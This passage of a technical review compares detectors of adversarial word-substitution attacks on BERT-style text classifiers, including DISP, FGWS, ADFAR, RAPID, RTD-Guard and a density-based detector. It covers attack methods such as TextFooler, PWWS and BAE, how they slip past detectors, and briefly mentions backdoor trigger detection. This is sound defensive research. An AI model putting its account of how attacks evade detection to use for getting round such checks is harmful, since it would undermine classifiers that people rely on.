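| Attack | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 / 56.7 / 71.8 | 50.5 / 56.4 / 67.2 |
| Prioritised | 61.4 / 74.0 / 85.1 | 61.8 / 65.4 / 77.6 |
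| Genetic | 37.7 / 77.5 / 85.6 | 43.2 / 63.7 / 68.1 |
| PWWS | 45.7 / 63.7 / 77.3 | 51.9 / 60.5 / 73.5 |

FGWS beats DISP in all eight comparisons, by 4.4 to 15.1 points. The largest margin again comes from the random attack on IMDb, with about 100 adversarial reviews, but the margins for PWWS are nearly as large, at 13.6 and 13.0. DISP beats naive substitution, the crudest rule, every time.

The IMDb results also come closest to a comparison at a strict false positive rate. DISP wrongly flagged 1.5% to 2.0% of the clean reviews, and FGWS 1.0% to 1.5%. At these rates, DISP caught 40.4% to 64.2% of the adversarial reviews and FGWS caught 56.6% to 75.8%, depending on the attack. The 2021 paper also tests FGWS with false positives limited to 1% and 5%, but reports no such figures for DISP.

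The comparison is less clear on SST-2, where FGWS had the higher false positive rate for three of the four attacks, at about 8% against about 6% for DISP. When Mozes and colleagues gave FGWS a confidence threshold meant to allow a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 21% to 25% of the adversarial sentences. DISP caught 46% to 52% of those from the prioritised attack, the genetic attack and PWWS, at false positive rates of 5.8% to 6.6%. DISP may therefore have been the better detector on short sentences at a strict limit in 2020. FGWS's own results at strict limits were better a year later, against RoBERTa, but without DISP's figures we can't tell which detector would have done better.

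Naive substitution looks much better if attacks are rare, because it wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of clean IMDb reviews. If one review in a hundred were adversarial and the attacker used the prioritised attack, then with the 2020 rates about 69% of the reviews it flagged would be adversarial, compared with 35% for FGWS and 29% for DISP. However, it would catch 44% of the adversarial reviews, while FGWS would catch 75%. The 69% is very uncertain, because the 0.2% rate comes from a handful of wrongly flagged reviews.

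The early version also reports accuracy on clean text when the classifier always reads the repaired text. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.2% to 89.6% with DISP and to 87.5% with FGWS. On IMDb, it fell from 90.8% to 90.1% with DISP and did not change with FGWS. For the CNN and the LSTM too, DISP reduced accuracy less on SST-2's short sentences, and FGWS reduced it less on IMDb's long reviews. One likely reason is that many ordinary words are rare in SST-2's smaller training vocabulary, so FGWS replaces more of the writer's own words.

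### Was the test fair to DISP?

FGWS had an advantage in 2021 because its frequency threshold was tuned on the prioritised attack, one of the four in the test, but this cannot explain much of its lead. FGWS led by only 2.4 and 4.0 F1 points on that attack. In 2020, both methods were adjusted on the random attack, and FGWS still won every comparison.

A more serious objection is that Zhou and colleagues trained DISP on five kinds of alteration, three of which change letters, while none of the four attacks in the comparison changes letters. DISP's training also included no synonyms chosen to mislead a classifier. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that DISP is the more general method. Their results therefore apply only to synonym attacks. FGWS would probably lose to DISP on misspellings, but their paper doesn't test this.

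DISP's wider training may even have hurt its performance here. The test texts had no apostrophes, which left fragments such as "ve" and a lone "s". Because DISP was trained to detect missing letters, it may well have treated "s" as a damaged "is", and it repeatedly replaced such fragments in the printed examples. These replacements seldom change a label, so they probably had little effect on its scores.

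The choice of attacks may also have helped FGWS, because the random attack, the prioritised attack and PWWS all take their substitutes from WordNet, which is where FGWS looks for replacements. Two words are synonyms in WordNet if they share an entry, so if an attack can replace "sweet" with "odoriferous", FGWS can find "sweet" by looking up "odoriferous". It then picks the most common candidate, which is often the original word, whereas DISP has to guess the original from the surrounding words.

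This overlap may explain part of FGWS's lead over DISP, but the results do not settle it. If the overlap were decisive, FGWS should do noticeably worse against the genetic attack, which uses embedding neighbours instead of WordNet. Its lead does vanish against that attack on SST-2, but on IMDb its lead is slightly larger for the genetic attack than for PWWS. FGWS also considers GloVe embedding neighbours, so it partly overlaps with the genetic attack too.

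Synonym attacks clearly disturb the context of the words they replace. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, a 2023 paper on a different defence, Ge, Hu and Zhao generated 20,981 adversarial texts with five attacks and compared their perplexity under GPT-2 with that of the originals. Average perplexity rose in all 30 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. For PWWS against BERT on IMDb, it roughly doubled, from 93 to 185. A detector cannot use this difference directly, because it never sees the original. Even so, DISP's failure to beat the word-frequency rule may have more to do with the alterations in its training data than with its reliance on context.

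### The independent rerun

In September 2021, Wang and colleagues tested DISP and FGWS again as baselines for their own detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote. They had a reason to favor their own detector, but not to favor either baseline over the other. They used 1,000 texts each from AG News, IMDb and Yahoo! Answers, which contains short questions and answers in ten topics. The attacked models were a CNN, BERT and RoBERTa.

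The five attacks were the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler, PSO and HLA. PSO uses a swarm of candidate solutions to search for the best combination of substitutes. In HLA, the attacker sees only the classifier's label, not its confidence. In all the results below, the attacker ignores the detector. The table gives averages over the five attacks, in per cent, for DISP, FGWS and the vote, in that order.

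| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy under attack | F1 | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | CNN | 36.8 | 84.2 / 84.4 / 93.2 | 76.0 / 77.1 / 86.0 |
| AG News | BERT | 65.2 | 78.9 / 87.1 / 92.1 | 84.6 / 88.4 / 91.7 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 75.7 / 83.1 / 91.6 | 85.0 / 87.4 / 90.8 |
| IMDb | CNN | 5.7 | 69.2 / 86.3 / 94.5 | 49.3 / 68.9 / 80.3 |
| IMDb | BERT | 14.6 | 79.6 / 91.8 / 96.5 | 66.6 / 82.0 / 88.7 |
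| IMDb | RoBERTa | 22.3 | 77.7 / 91.6 / 96.3 | 68.6 / 83.7 / 90.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 4.2 | 68.9 / 78.6 / 92.8 | 38.6 / 45.6 / 62.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 15.5 | 76.0 / 88.8 / 93.0 | 52.4 / 63.8 / 69.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | RoBERTa | 26.0 | 68.3 / 87.7 / 89.8 | 51.7 / 64.7 / 67.7 |

(For BERT on AG News, the paper prints an average restored accuracy of 92.8% for the vote, but its five results average 91.7%.)

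Counting each attack separately gives 45 comparisons between DISP and FGWS. FGWS has the higher F1 in 40 of them and the higher restored accuracy in 41. All of DISP's wins are on the CNN, most of them on AG News, and it is hard to tell why from the published figures. FGWS leads by an average of 11.2 points of F1 across all 45 comparisons. Its average lead is smallest for HLA, at 6.0 points, and largest for TextFooler, at 16.6. In the worst case for DISP, TextFooler against the CNN on IMDb, DISP scores 61.2% and FGWS scores 90.0%.

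Where the rerun overlaps with the earlier tests, DISP's results are similar. For the genetic attack on IMDb, its F1 was 77.5% against BERT in 2020, 78.3% against RoBERTa in 2021, and 77.5% and 77.4% against the two models in the rerun. This suggests that Mozes and colleagues did not train DISP badly. FGWS did better in the rerun than in their tests, with 90.1% against RoBERTa instead of 85.4%. For PWWS on RoBERTa and IMDb, its lead over DISP grew from 6.9 to 19.1 points.

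The rerun's results table gives F1 but not the true and false positive rates, so a difference in false alarms could account for some of the lead. Wang and colleagues say they tuned both baselines as the original papers did, but they don't say which altered texts DISP was trained on. All three defences kept accuracy on clean text within 1.5 points of the undefended classifier's, so they don't differ much in how much they harm it.

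The vote beats both other methods in all 45 comparisons. This is a particular problem for DISP because its original tests had no control that replaced words at random, and the vote is close to one. The vote detects more attacks than DISP without trying to find the words the attacker changed. The comparison isn't exact, since the vote combines many altered copies of the text while DISP repairs the text once.

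Some attacks can be reversed by changing only a word or two. TextFooler changed about nine words in a news report about flaws in tabbed browsing. DISP replaced two of the substitutes, changing "other" to "the" and "warn" to "said". FGWS changed one substitute, "hallmarks", back to "features", and also changed "spoofing", which TextFooler had not altered, to "spoof". Either repair returned the CNN to the correct label, with 56.6% confidence after DISP and 61.5% after FGWS, because the attack had left the CNN barely confident in the wrong label.

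### A test that includes failed attacks

Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CASN*, included both methods among the baselines for a new detector. They attacked a BERT classifier using 3,000 texts each from IMDb and AG News and the 872 validation sentences of SST-2. Their main test counted every altered text as adversarial, whether or not it fooled the classifier. The table gives F1 in per cent, with DISP's score before FGWS's.

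| Attack | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-adjusted | 58.9 / 68.2 | 67.3 / 80.9 | 61.5 / 74.6 |
| BAE | 66.1 / 68.9 | 67.6 / 81.3 | 80.8 / 75.1 |
| TextFooler | 72.3 / 71.7 | 67.4 / 81.2 | 88.4 / 77.6 |
| PWWS | 73.3 / 74.2 | 65.3 / 80.5 | 84.1 / 81.9 |

FGWS beats DISP in eight of the twelve comparisons and loses the other four. On IMDb, DISP scores about the same as a detector that flags every text (66.7%). On AG News, DISP wins three of the four comparisons, by up to 10.8 points. Bao and colleagues suggest that the attacks preserve meaning poorly in news reports, which would make the substituted words easier to notice in context.

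The same table gives accuracy, the share of all texts that each detector classified correctly. The order is reversed on this measure, with DISP ahead in eight comparisons and FGWS in four. FGWS does better on IMDb by both measures, but DISP has the higher accuracy in every comparison on SST-2 and AG News, by as much as 16 points.

Five of DISP's twelve results combine an F1 and an accuracy that cannot both occur on a balanced test set, although the paper describes the test set as balanced. On AG News with the TF-adjusted attack, for example, DISP's F1 is 61.5% and its accuracy is 85.8%. On a balanced set, a detector with that F1 could reach an accuracy of at most 72.2%, even with no false alarms. If DISP's figures come from a set with more clean texts than altered ones, its F1 is too low for a fair comparison with FGWS, and its accuracy is not comparable either.

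FGWS's figures are consistent with a balanced set, but they imply that it flagged 15% to 49% of the clean texts. Such rates are common when the threshold is chosen for the highest F1, but a detector with them would be useless in practice. On IMDb, where both methods' scores are consistent with a balanced set, DISP seems to have flagged 30% to 39% of the clean reviews and FGWS 25% to 32%. FGWS also caught more of the altered reviews, so it did outperform DISP on that dataset.

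DISP's false positive rate on IMDb was about 2% in 2020, so a rate above 30% suggests a different rule for deciding whether a text is adversarial. Bao and colleagues may have flagged every text with at least one suspicious word. Such a rule produces more false positives on long texts, which would explain why DISP did so much worse on IMDb than on the datasets with shorter texts.

The same rule would help DISP with failed attacks, which are probably harder for FGWS to catch. Some of the results fit this explanation. On TextFooler's attacks against BERT on AG News, FGWS's F1 fell from 91.5% in the 2021 rerun to 77.6% here, while DISP's rose from 81.1% to 88.4%. On PWWS's attacks, DISP's F1 also rose, from 70.3% to 84.1%. But FGWS's barely changed, from 82.5% to 81.9%, even though PWWS fails more often than TextFooler on this dataset and so should have been harder for FGWS to detect.

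## Have later discriminators that read the text done better?

DISP was trained on letter changes and randomly chosen words, and it mostly did worse than FGWS when the attacker used synonyms. Researchers trained most later discriminators on the output of real attack programs, to classify each text as a whole. The newest system, RTD-Guard, uses a discriminator that was not trained on attacks.

### ADFAR: one model, two outputs

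Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, built the discriminator into the classifier. Their system, ADFAR, is a single BERT model that condenses a text into one vector, h_0. One output layer turns h_0 into class probabilities, and another into the probability that somebody has altered the text. Each layer computes softmax(W · h_0 + b) with its own W and b, and training minimises the sum of the two cross-entropy losses.

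They ran TextFooler on the training texts and kept both the clean and the altered versions. They trained the detector on these alone, and the classifier on these plus a second copy of each text in which a frequency rule had replaced a quarter of the words.

The same rule repairs flagged texts when the system is in use. It selects 30% of the words, first taking those that occur fewer than 200 times in a public frequency list and then choosing others at random. For each selected word, it finds the 20 nearest neighbours in embedding space, keeps the ten most common, and substitutes one of them at random. The classifier then labels the new text. Texts that the detector doesn't flag keep their original label.

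The detection test used 500 clean and 500 altered texts from each of two collections of film-review sentences, MR and SST-2. ADFAR caught 84.0% of the altered sentences on MR and 90.0% on SST-2, with F1 scores of 86.9% and 88.9%. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 9% and 12% of the clean ones. The test counted a sentence as flagged by DISP if DISP marked at least one word as suspicious, a direct test that was missing from the comparison with FGWS. DISP caught more of the altered sentences (92.0% and 94.2%), but it seems to have flagged more than 40% of the clean sentences on MR and more than 60% on SST-2. DISP is of little use on whole texts without the victim classifier to filter its results.

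Bao, Wang and Zhao did not run FGWS. ADFAR's 88.9% is higher than FGWS's F1 on SST-2 against BERT and RoBERTa, which was between 67% and 80% in the comparisons described earlier, but ADFAR's detector had trained on TextFooler, the attack used to test it.

Another experiment measures the discriminator's contribution separately from the frequency rule's. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above and gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with and without a TextFooler attack.

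| Defence | MR, clean | MR, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 16.9 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 | 34.6 | 92.6 | 48.8 |
| Frequency swaps on every text | 85.0 | 72.8 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| Swaps on flagged texts only (ADFAR) | 86.6 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

Most of the protection comes from the swaps. Adding the discriminator lowers accuracy under attack by 7 to 9 points, because the altered texts it misses go to the classifier unrepaired. It also raises accuracy on clean text by a little under 2 points, because it limits the damage that the swaps do to ordinary text. On these figures, adding the discriminator improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one text in six is an attack, which is true of most systems.

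ADFAR is also smaller and faster than DISP. It has 110 million parameters to DISP's 330 million (counting the classifier) and takes 18.1 milliseconds per MR sentence, compared with 38.9 for DISP and 15.7 for BERT with no defence.

### Misspellings are quick to learn

A year later, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, used a separate BERT model as the detector and measured how many altered texts were needed to train it. With DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 95.0% within the first 100 altered texts (and as many clean ones). With TextFooler, accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 74.6% over the same range and kept improving markedly up to about 4,000 altered texts.

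They suggest that a misspelling usually produces a string outside the model's vocabulary, an obvious surface feature, while a poor synonym is wrong only in its grammar or meaning. BERT splits "delihgts" into fragments that rarely occur together in clean text. In "offers enough delights", "enough" is a familiar token that is odd only in context.

The detector thus learns fastest on attacks that a spelling corrector already handles, and slowly on those that FGWS handles without a trained detector. Generating the training examples also takes many queries to the victim classifier. TextFooler averaged 77 queries per text in tests by Morris and colleagues, so 4,000 altered texts would take roughly 300,000.

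When trained and tested on the same attack, the detectors had F1 scores of 91.6% to 98.5% for DeepWordBug and 81.5% to 92.5% for two word-level attacks, TextFooler and BertAttack. BertAttack's texts were about as easy to detect as TextFooler's, though they ought to read more naturally because BertAttack, like BAE, takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for a blank. Again, the tests did not include FGWS.

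The detector's probabilities are nearly always below 0.1 or above 0.9. Moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing, so a defender who needs a false positive rate of 1% would have to look for a threshold above 0.9.

### RAPID and its low false positive rate

Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, also trained the detector and the classifier as one model. Their system, RAPID, learns from the output of three word-level attacks (BAE, PWWS and TextFooler), including the failed attempts. A third loss trains the model to give altered texts their correct class.

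They ran DISP and FGWS on the same attacks against BERT. The table gives the percentage of adversarial texts that each method caught for PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, in that order. Amazon is a collection of product reviews.

| Dataset | DISP | FGWS | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 55.5 / 53.8 / 45.3 | 65.2 / 68.9 / 44.3 | 90.1 / 90.3 / 57.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 61.7 / 50.7 / 54.8 | 65.8 / 68.6 / 58.6 | 87.3 / 87.5 / 82.5 |
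| SST-2 | 38.9 / 37.8 / 36.6 | 40.3 / 42.8 / 43.8 | 94.0 / 94.0 / 79.0 |
| Amazon | 41.9 / 43.1 / 40.3 | 44.5 / 45.8 / 42.3 | 97.3 / 93.9 / 80.6 |

FGWS catches more adversarial text than DISP in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which adds to the evidence that it detects word substitutions better. RAPID beats FGWS in all 12, by 13 to 54 points.

RAPID wrongly flags only about 2% of clean texts. If 1% of texts were adversarial and RAPID caught 94% of them, about a third of the texts it flagged would be adversarial. At the customary false positive rate of 10%, fewer than one in ten would be.

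The size of RAPID's lead is less certain, because Yang and Li do not give false positive rates for DISP and FGWS. In their results, FGWS catches only 40.3% of the PWWS attacks on SST-2, whereas Yoo and colleagues found that it caught 79.9% at a false positive rate of 10%. A much stricter threshold would explain the difference, and might also make the comparison fairer to RAPID than it looks. RAPID was also trained on all three attacks in the table.

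Their results for Randomized Substitution and Vote are doubtful. It appears to do worse than FGWS on SST-2 and Amazon, but its 12 detection rates are identical to those another table gives for RAPID itself with a different repair method. Repair comes after detection and should not affect it, so one set of figures was almost certainly copied by mistake.

To repair a flagged text, RAPID runs PWWS against it until the predicted label changes. It does this three times and keeps the label of the version most similar to the other two. Yang and Li report that this corrects 99.99% of adversarial Amazon reviews and say that it repairs their meaning. A simpler explanation for datasets with two classes is that if an attack has changed a review's label from "positive" to "negative", any further successful attack must change it back. The results on AG News (96 to 97%) and Yahoo! Answers (92 to 96%) are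 stronger evidence, because those datasets have more than two classes and a changed label could still be wrong. If RAPID flags a clean text by mistake, the same step would usually replace a correct label with an incorrect one.

### Attacks missing from the training data

A discriminator trained on attacks may learn patterns specific to the attack programs used in its training. Zhu and colleagues make this objection to DISP, ADFAR and similar systems. Several experiments have tested it, with mixed results.

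Bao, Wang and Zhao trained ADFAR only on TextFooler but also tested it against PWWS and the genetic attack. On MR, it recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler, 77% of that lost to PWWS and 76% of that lost to the genetic attack. On SST-2, it recovered 64%, 68% and 62%, respectively. So the defence as a whole works about as well against synonym attacks it wasn't trained on. How well the detector works is less clear, because adversarial training also made the classifier more resistant, and the experiment measured only accuracy.

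In the 2022 study, Wang, Bao and colleagues trained a general detector on four attacks and four datasets at once, then tested it on three further attacks. The table gives the F1 in per cent, averaged over the datasets tested. The four datasets are MR, SST-2, IMDb and MNLI, in which the classifier decides how two sentences relate. The sentence-level attacks, which rewrite a whole sentence, did not suit IMDb's long reviews.

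| Level of attack | In training | New |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | DeepWordBug 96.3 | TextBugger 93.4 |
| Words | TextFooler 88.8, BertAttack 87.7 | Genetic attack 84.9 |
| Whole sentences | SCPN 93.4 | GAN 87.8 |

The detector scores 3 to 6 points lower on the new attacks than on those in training. It does worst on the genetic attack on IMDb, where it caught 70.9% of the altered reviews, compared with 83.2% for TextFooler and 86.7% for BertAttack. Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that adversarial texts share features that a general detector can learn. However, for every new attack, the training data included another attack of the same level. The researchers acknowledge that training on a few specific attacks may limit the detector, but they expect the effect to be small because attacks of the same level produce similar texts.

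Yang and Li gave RAPID a harder test by training it on three word-level attacks and testing it on four others, including DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The figures again show the share of adversarial texts caught.

| New attack | AG News | Yahoo! Answers | SST-2 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 68.5 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| IGA, a genetic attack | 76.7 | 82.7 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 72.7 | 72.7 | 95.4 | 87.0 |
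| CLARE | 62.8 | 64.9 | 62.5 | 60.4 |

RAPID does fairly well on PSO and IGA, although on AG News it misses a quarter to a third of the texts they produce, compared with a tenth for PWWS and TextFooler. It also detects most of the misspellings even though its training data contained none, perhaps because they are conspicuous.

CLARE is the exception. Like BAE, it uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the context, so one might expect training on BAE to prepare RAPID for it. But RAPID misses more than a third of CLARE's texts on every dataset. Yang and Li suggest adding CLARE to the training data, which would help against CLARE but not against whatever attack comes next. (They also give RAPID's best detection rate on new attacks as 98.67%, a figure that belongs to the repair results. The best detection rate is 95.4%.)

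A further test used 100 adversarial texts per dataset, written by ChatGPT-3.5. The classifier labelled 61% to 82% of them correctly after RAPID's repair, compared with 37% to 59% with Randomized Substitution and Vote. The test measured only the accuracy of the final labels, so RAPID's detection rate for text altered by a large language model remains unknown.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a BERT spam filter trained on messages with visible or invisible characters inserted. The filter is a hardened classifier with no separate detector. Against five new attacks similar to the visible insertions, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full range of attacks. The gap was 4.0 points when the attacker reordered characters and 19.8 points when the attacker used lookalike characters from other alphabets. Training carried over to similar alterations but much less to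 an attack that works differently, as with CLARE.

### Replaced-token detection

One way around the problem is to train the discriminator on something more general than attacks. *ELECTRA* (2020) introduced replaced-token detection, a way to pre-train a language model on ordinary text. A program blanks out some of the tokens in a passage, typically 15%, and a generator network fills each blank with a plausible guess. A second network, the discriminator, receives the completed passage and estimates whether each token is the original.

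Suppose the passage is "This film offers many delights and surprises" and the program blanks out "offers" and "delights". If the generator fills in "has" and "delights", the correct label for "has" is "replaced", but "delights" counts as "original" because it matches the word in the passage.

ELECTRA's discriminator computes p_i, the probability that token i is a replacement, in almost the same way as DISP, and it also learns by reducing the cross-entropy. However, DISP learned from randomly altered film reviews, while ELECTRA's discriminator learns from a large general corpus in which a language model, the generator, has chosen the substitutes. The generator trains alongside the discriminator, so the substitutes become harder to spot as the generator improves.

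After pre-training, researchers usually discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator for another task, such as sentiment classification. Zhu and colleagues instead use the discriminator without fine-tuning, for the task it was pre-trained on. They say they are the first to apply its pre-trained ability to adversarial text.

The idea had a precedent in work on backdoors, where an attacker plants a trigger word in a classifier's training data so that the word later produces a label the attacker chose. *BFClass* (2021) used ELECTRA's discriminator to find such triggers, on the grounds that a human attacker inserting a word is much like a language model replacing one. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) added the discriminator to another detector and treated a text as poisoned if any token looked replaced. Adding it removed many false alarms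 but let some poisoned texts through.

### How RTD-Guard reaches a verdict

RTD-Guard uses the largest public ELECTRA discriminator, with 335 million parameters, and two queries to the victim classifier f:

1. The discriminator computes p_i for every token in the incoming text x.
2. RTD-Guard blanks out the five tokens with the highest p_i, which gives a new text x_m.
3. The classifier processes both texts. Let c be the class it predicts for x.
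4. RTD-Guard flags the text if (f(x)_c − f(x_m)_c)² > 0.09, meaning that the classifier's confidence in c has changed by more than 0.3.

In one example, TextFooler-style substitutions turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter" in a news report about an e-mail scam. This changed the classifier's prediction from "science and technology" to "world", with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard blanked out "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" in the headline. The classifier then predicted "science and technology" again, with 96% confidence. Its confidence in "world" fell by at least 0.50, which gives a score of at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

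The discriminator doesn't have to find every substitute. In a report on Olympic cycling, the attacker had replaced 11 words, for example changing "medal" to "decorating" and "Wednesday" to "Domingos". The five blanks covered fewer than half of the substitutes, but the classifier's confidence in "sports" returned to 98%.

RTD-Guard uses its discriminator only to choose which five tokens to blank out in each text, however natural they are. It then decides whether the text is adversarial based on how the classifier's output changes. FGWS works similarly, but it picks rare words rather than words that don't fit their context, and it replaces them instead of blanking them out.

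### RTD-Guard against the simple detectors

Zhu and colleagues used the attacks and texts that Yoo and colleagues had collected, with BERT as the victim. They compared RTD-Guard with FGWS, GPT-2 perplexity and four detectors that examine the classifier's internals or responses. One of these four, GradMask, differs from RTD-Guard mainly in how it finds the words to blank out. It uses the classifier's gradients, which measure how strongly each word influences the prediction. The table gives the TPR, in per cent, at a false positive rate of 10%.

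| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | GradMask | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5 | 82.4 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| AG News | PWWS | 66.2 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 98.1 |
| AG News | BAE | 23.0 | 65.0 | 90.6 | 98.1 |
| AG News | TF-adjusted | 31.4 | 64.1 | 99.0 | 100 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 43.9 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 33.3 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 98.1 |
| IMDb | BAE | 23.7 | 62.1 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
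| IMDb | TF-adjusted | 24.6 | 72.6 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 39.8 | 84.7 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 37.6 | 88.9 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| Yelp | BAE | 17.8 | 62.4 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Yelp | TF-adjusted | 13.9 | 79.7 | 100 | 100 |

RTD-Guard catches more attacks than FGWS in all 12 cases, by 7 to 37 points. Its AUC ranges from 96.5% to 98.9%, compared with 70.3% to 91.0% for FGWS. Its leads are smallest on PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the same dictionary FGWS uses, and largest on BAE and TF-adjusted. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) had already found that FGWS does much worse against BAE, whose substitutes fit the context and need not be rare.

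BAE is also a favourable case for RTD-Guard, because its substitutes come from a language model filling in blanks, as in ELECTRA's pre-training. PWWS is a better test of an unfamiliar attack because it takes its words from a dictionary, and RTD-Guard catches about 98% of those texts too. The attacks themselves are all new to the discriminator, and its results vary much less across them than RAPID's do.

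The 100% score for TF-adjusted on AG News comes from a few hundred texts at most, because the attack succeeds on only about 5% of the reports. At a false positive rate of 10%, catching more attacks also does little for precision. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, about 9% of the texts that RTD-Guard flagged would be adversarial, compared with 7% for FGWS at its average TPR of 77%. Zhu and colleagues give no results at lower false positive rates.

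RTD-Guard was the fastest detector tested, processing 2,444 AG News texts in 35.3 seconds, compared with 78.3 for FGWS, 123.1 for perplexity and 168.3 for GradMask. The paper describes this as only marginally more than the classifier's own running time, but the classifier alone took 8.9 seconds, so the system takes about four times as long with the defence.

### Discriminator, pre-training or access to the classifier?

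GradMask is the most useful comparison for explaining RTD-Guard's advantage. Averaged over the 12 cases, FGWS catches 77% of the attacks, GradMask 95% and RTD-Guard 98%. A defender can therefore get most of the improvement over FGWS without a discriminator, by blanking out influential words and watching the classifier's confidence. The discriminator adds about 3 percentage points on average and up to 7.5 on single attacks. It also removes the need for gradients, which a company that rents its classifier would not have.

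Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how blanking out words affects clean text. Gradients identify the words that matter most for the prediction, so blanking them out in a clean review removes words such as "wonderful" and causes false alarms. GradMask worked best with one or two blanks and got worse with more. The words that look least natural in a clean text tend to be names and connecting words, which the classifier usually doesn't need. This explanation fits reviews better than news, where a name can reveal the topic, but RTD-Guard does equally well on AG News.

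How the suspicious tokens are replaced or removed hardly affects detection. On AG News, Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting them, replacing them with a marker for unknown words, and replacing them with a language model's guesses. The TPR was between 95.2% and 100% in every case. DISP's second BERT model, which estimates a replacement for each flagged word, may therefore be unnecessary for detection, although a system that has to supply the right label still needs to repair the text in some way.

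Model size doesn't explain the gain either. The smallest ELECTRA discriminator has 14 million parameters, about an eighth as many as the BERT model in DISP, and catches 96% of the attacks on average. That is well above FGWS but barely above GradMask, so most of the larger discriminator's 3-point lead over GradMask comes from its size. Even the largest discriminator is small by current standards, and these experiments do not show how well a large language model would do if asked to point out the altered words.

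Pre-training probably matters, but no experiment isolates its effect. Zhu and colleagues did not run DISP or ADFAR, and none of these studies fine-tuned ELECTRA and BERT discriminators on the same altered texts. The closest evidence comes from systems in which the detector and classifier share one model. ADFAR's accuracy under attack on SST-2 was 73.8% with BERT, 77.6% with RoBERTa and 83.0% with ELECTRA, although the undefended models were about equally vulnerable. But on MR, ELECTRA and RoBERTa both scored about 71%. Yang and Li replaced BERT in RAPID with DeBERTa, and the version they cite was pre-trained in ELECTRA's style. Detection improved in 11 of 12 cases, mostly by about two points or less. It rose by 6 points for PWWS on AG News, by 8 for BAE on Yahoo! Answers, and from 57.6% to 90.2% for BAE on AG News. Yang and Li had attributed BERT's 57.6% to a lack of news in its pre-training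 text, but BERT detected PWWS and TextFooler attacks on the same news reports 90% of the time.

ADFAR and RAPID have an obvious advantage over DISP because their detectors were trained on real attacks, often the same ones used in the test. RTD-Guard wasn't trained on real attacks, but it depends on the classifier's reaction for every verdict. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) also relies on adversarial texts being unstable when important words are masked, but it chooses those words without a replaced-token discriminator.

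Zhu and colleagues did not compare RTD-Guard with blanking out five random tokens or with flagging texts from the discriminator's probabilities alone. These two controls would show how much its performance depends on reading the text. They tested only BERT classifiers, English text and word-level attacks, and they warn that the method needs a discriminator trained for the language in question. They also left out SST-2, so short texts remain untested. Blanking out five tokens would remove about a third of a typical SST-2 sentence.

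## Is it better to watch the classifier than the text?

FGWS and RTD-Guard change a few words and then check the classifier's confidence. Other detectors use only the numbers the classifier produces for a text, or how those numbers change when a word is removed. The reasoning is that an attacker can avoid rare words and odd phrases, but every successful attack has to change the classifier's label, and this may leave a trace inside the classifier however natural the text sounds.

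### A map of clean text

Robust density estimation (RDE), the detector of Yoo and colleagues, learns from clean text alone. BERT and RoBERTa condense each text into 768 numbers, called features, from which a final layer computes the logits. Texts of the same class have similar features and so form a cloud in a space of 768 dimensions. RDE describes the cloud of each class k by its mean μ_k and its covariance matrix Σ_k, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. It assumes that the cloud is Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. The likelihood of a text with features z is then

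p(z | k) ∝ exp( −½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k) )

RDE flags the text if this likelihood is too low for the class that the classifier predicted.

The exponent measures how far the text lies from the mean, in units of the class's spread. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a text 0.5 away from the mean on the first feature is ordinary (0.5² / 1² = 0.25). A text 0.5 away on the second is five standard deviations out (0.5² / 0.1² = 25), and its likelihood is about 240,000 times lower. Adversarial texts tend to lie far from the mean because an attack normally stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just across the boundary instead of in the middle of its new class.

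With all 768 features, the calculation becomes unreliable. Some combinations of BERT's features hardly vary, with variances of around 10⁻¹², or a standard deviation of one millionth. An error of 0.001 in the estimated mean then counts as 1,000 standard deviations. RDE therefore first applies kernel principal component analysis, which keeps only the 100 directions along which the training texts vary most. The kernel allows these directions to follow curved patterns in the original features. On IMDb with BERT, kernel principal component analysis caught 5 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the ordinary version.

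The second difficulty is that a few stray training texts can distort the mean and the covariance. RDE uses a standard statistical remedy, the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the subset of training texts (by default a little over half) whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A small determinant means a compact cluster, so the search leaves out the strays. Fitting takes about 25 seconds. After that, RDE needs only one pass through the classifier for each text, which the defender has to run anyway.

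### Thirty combinations

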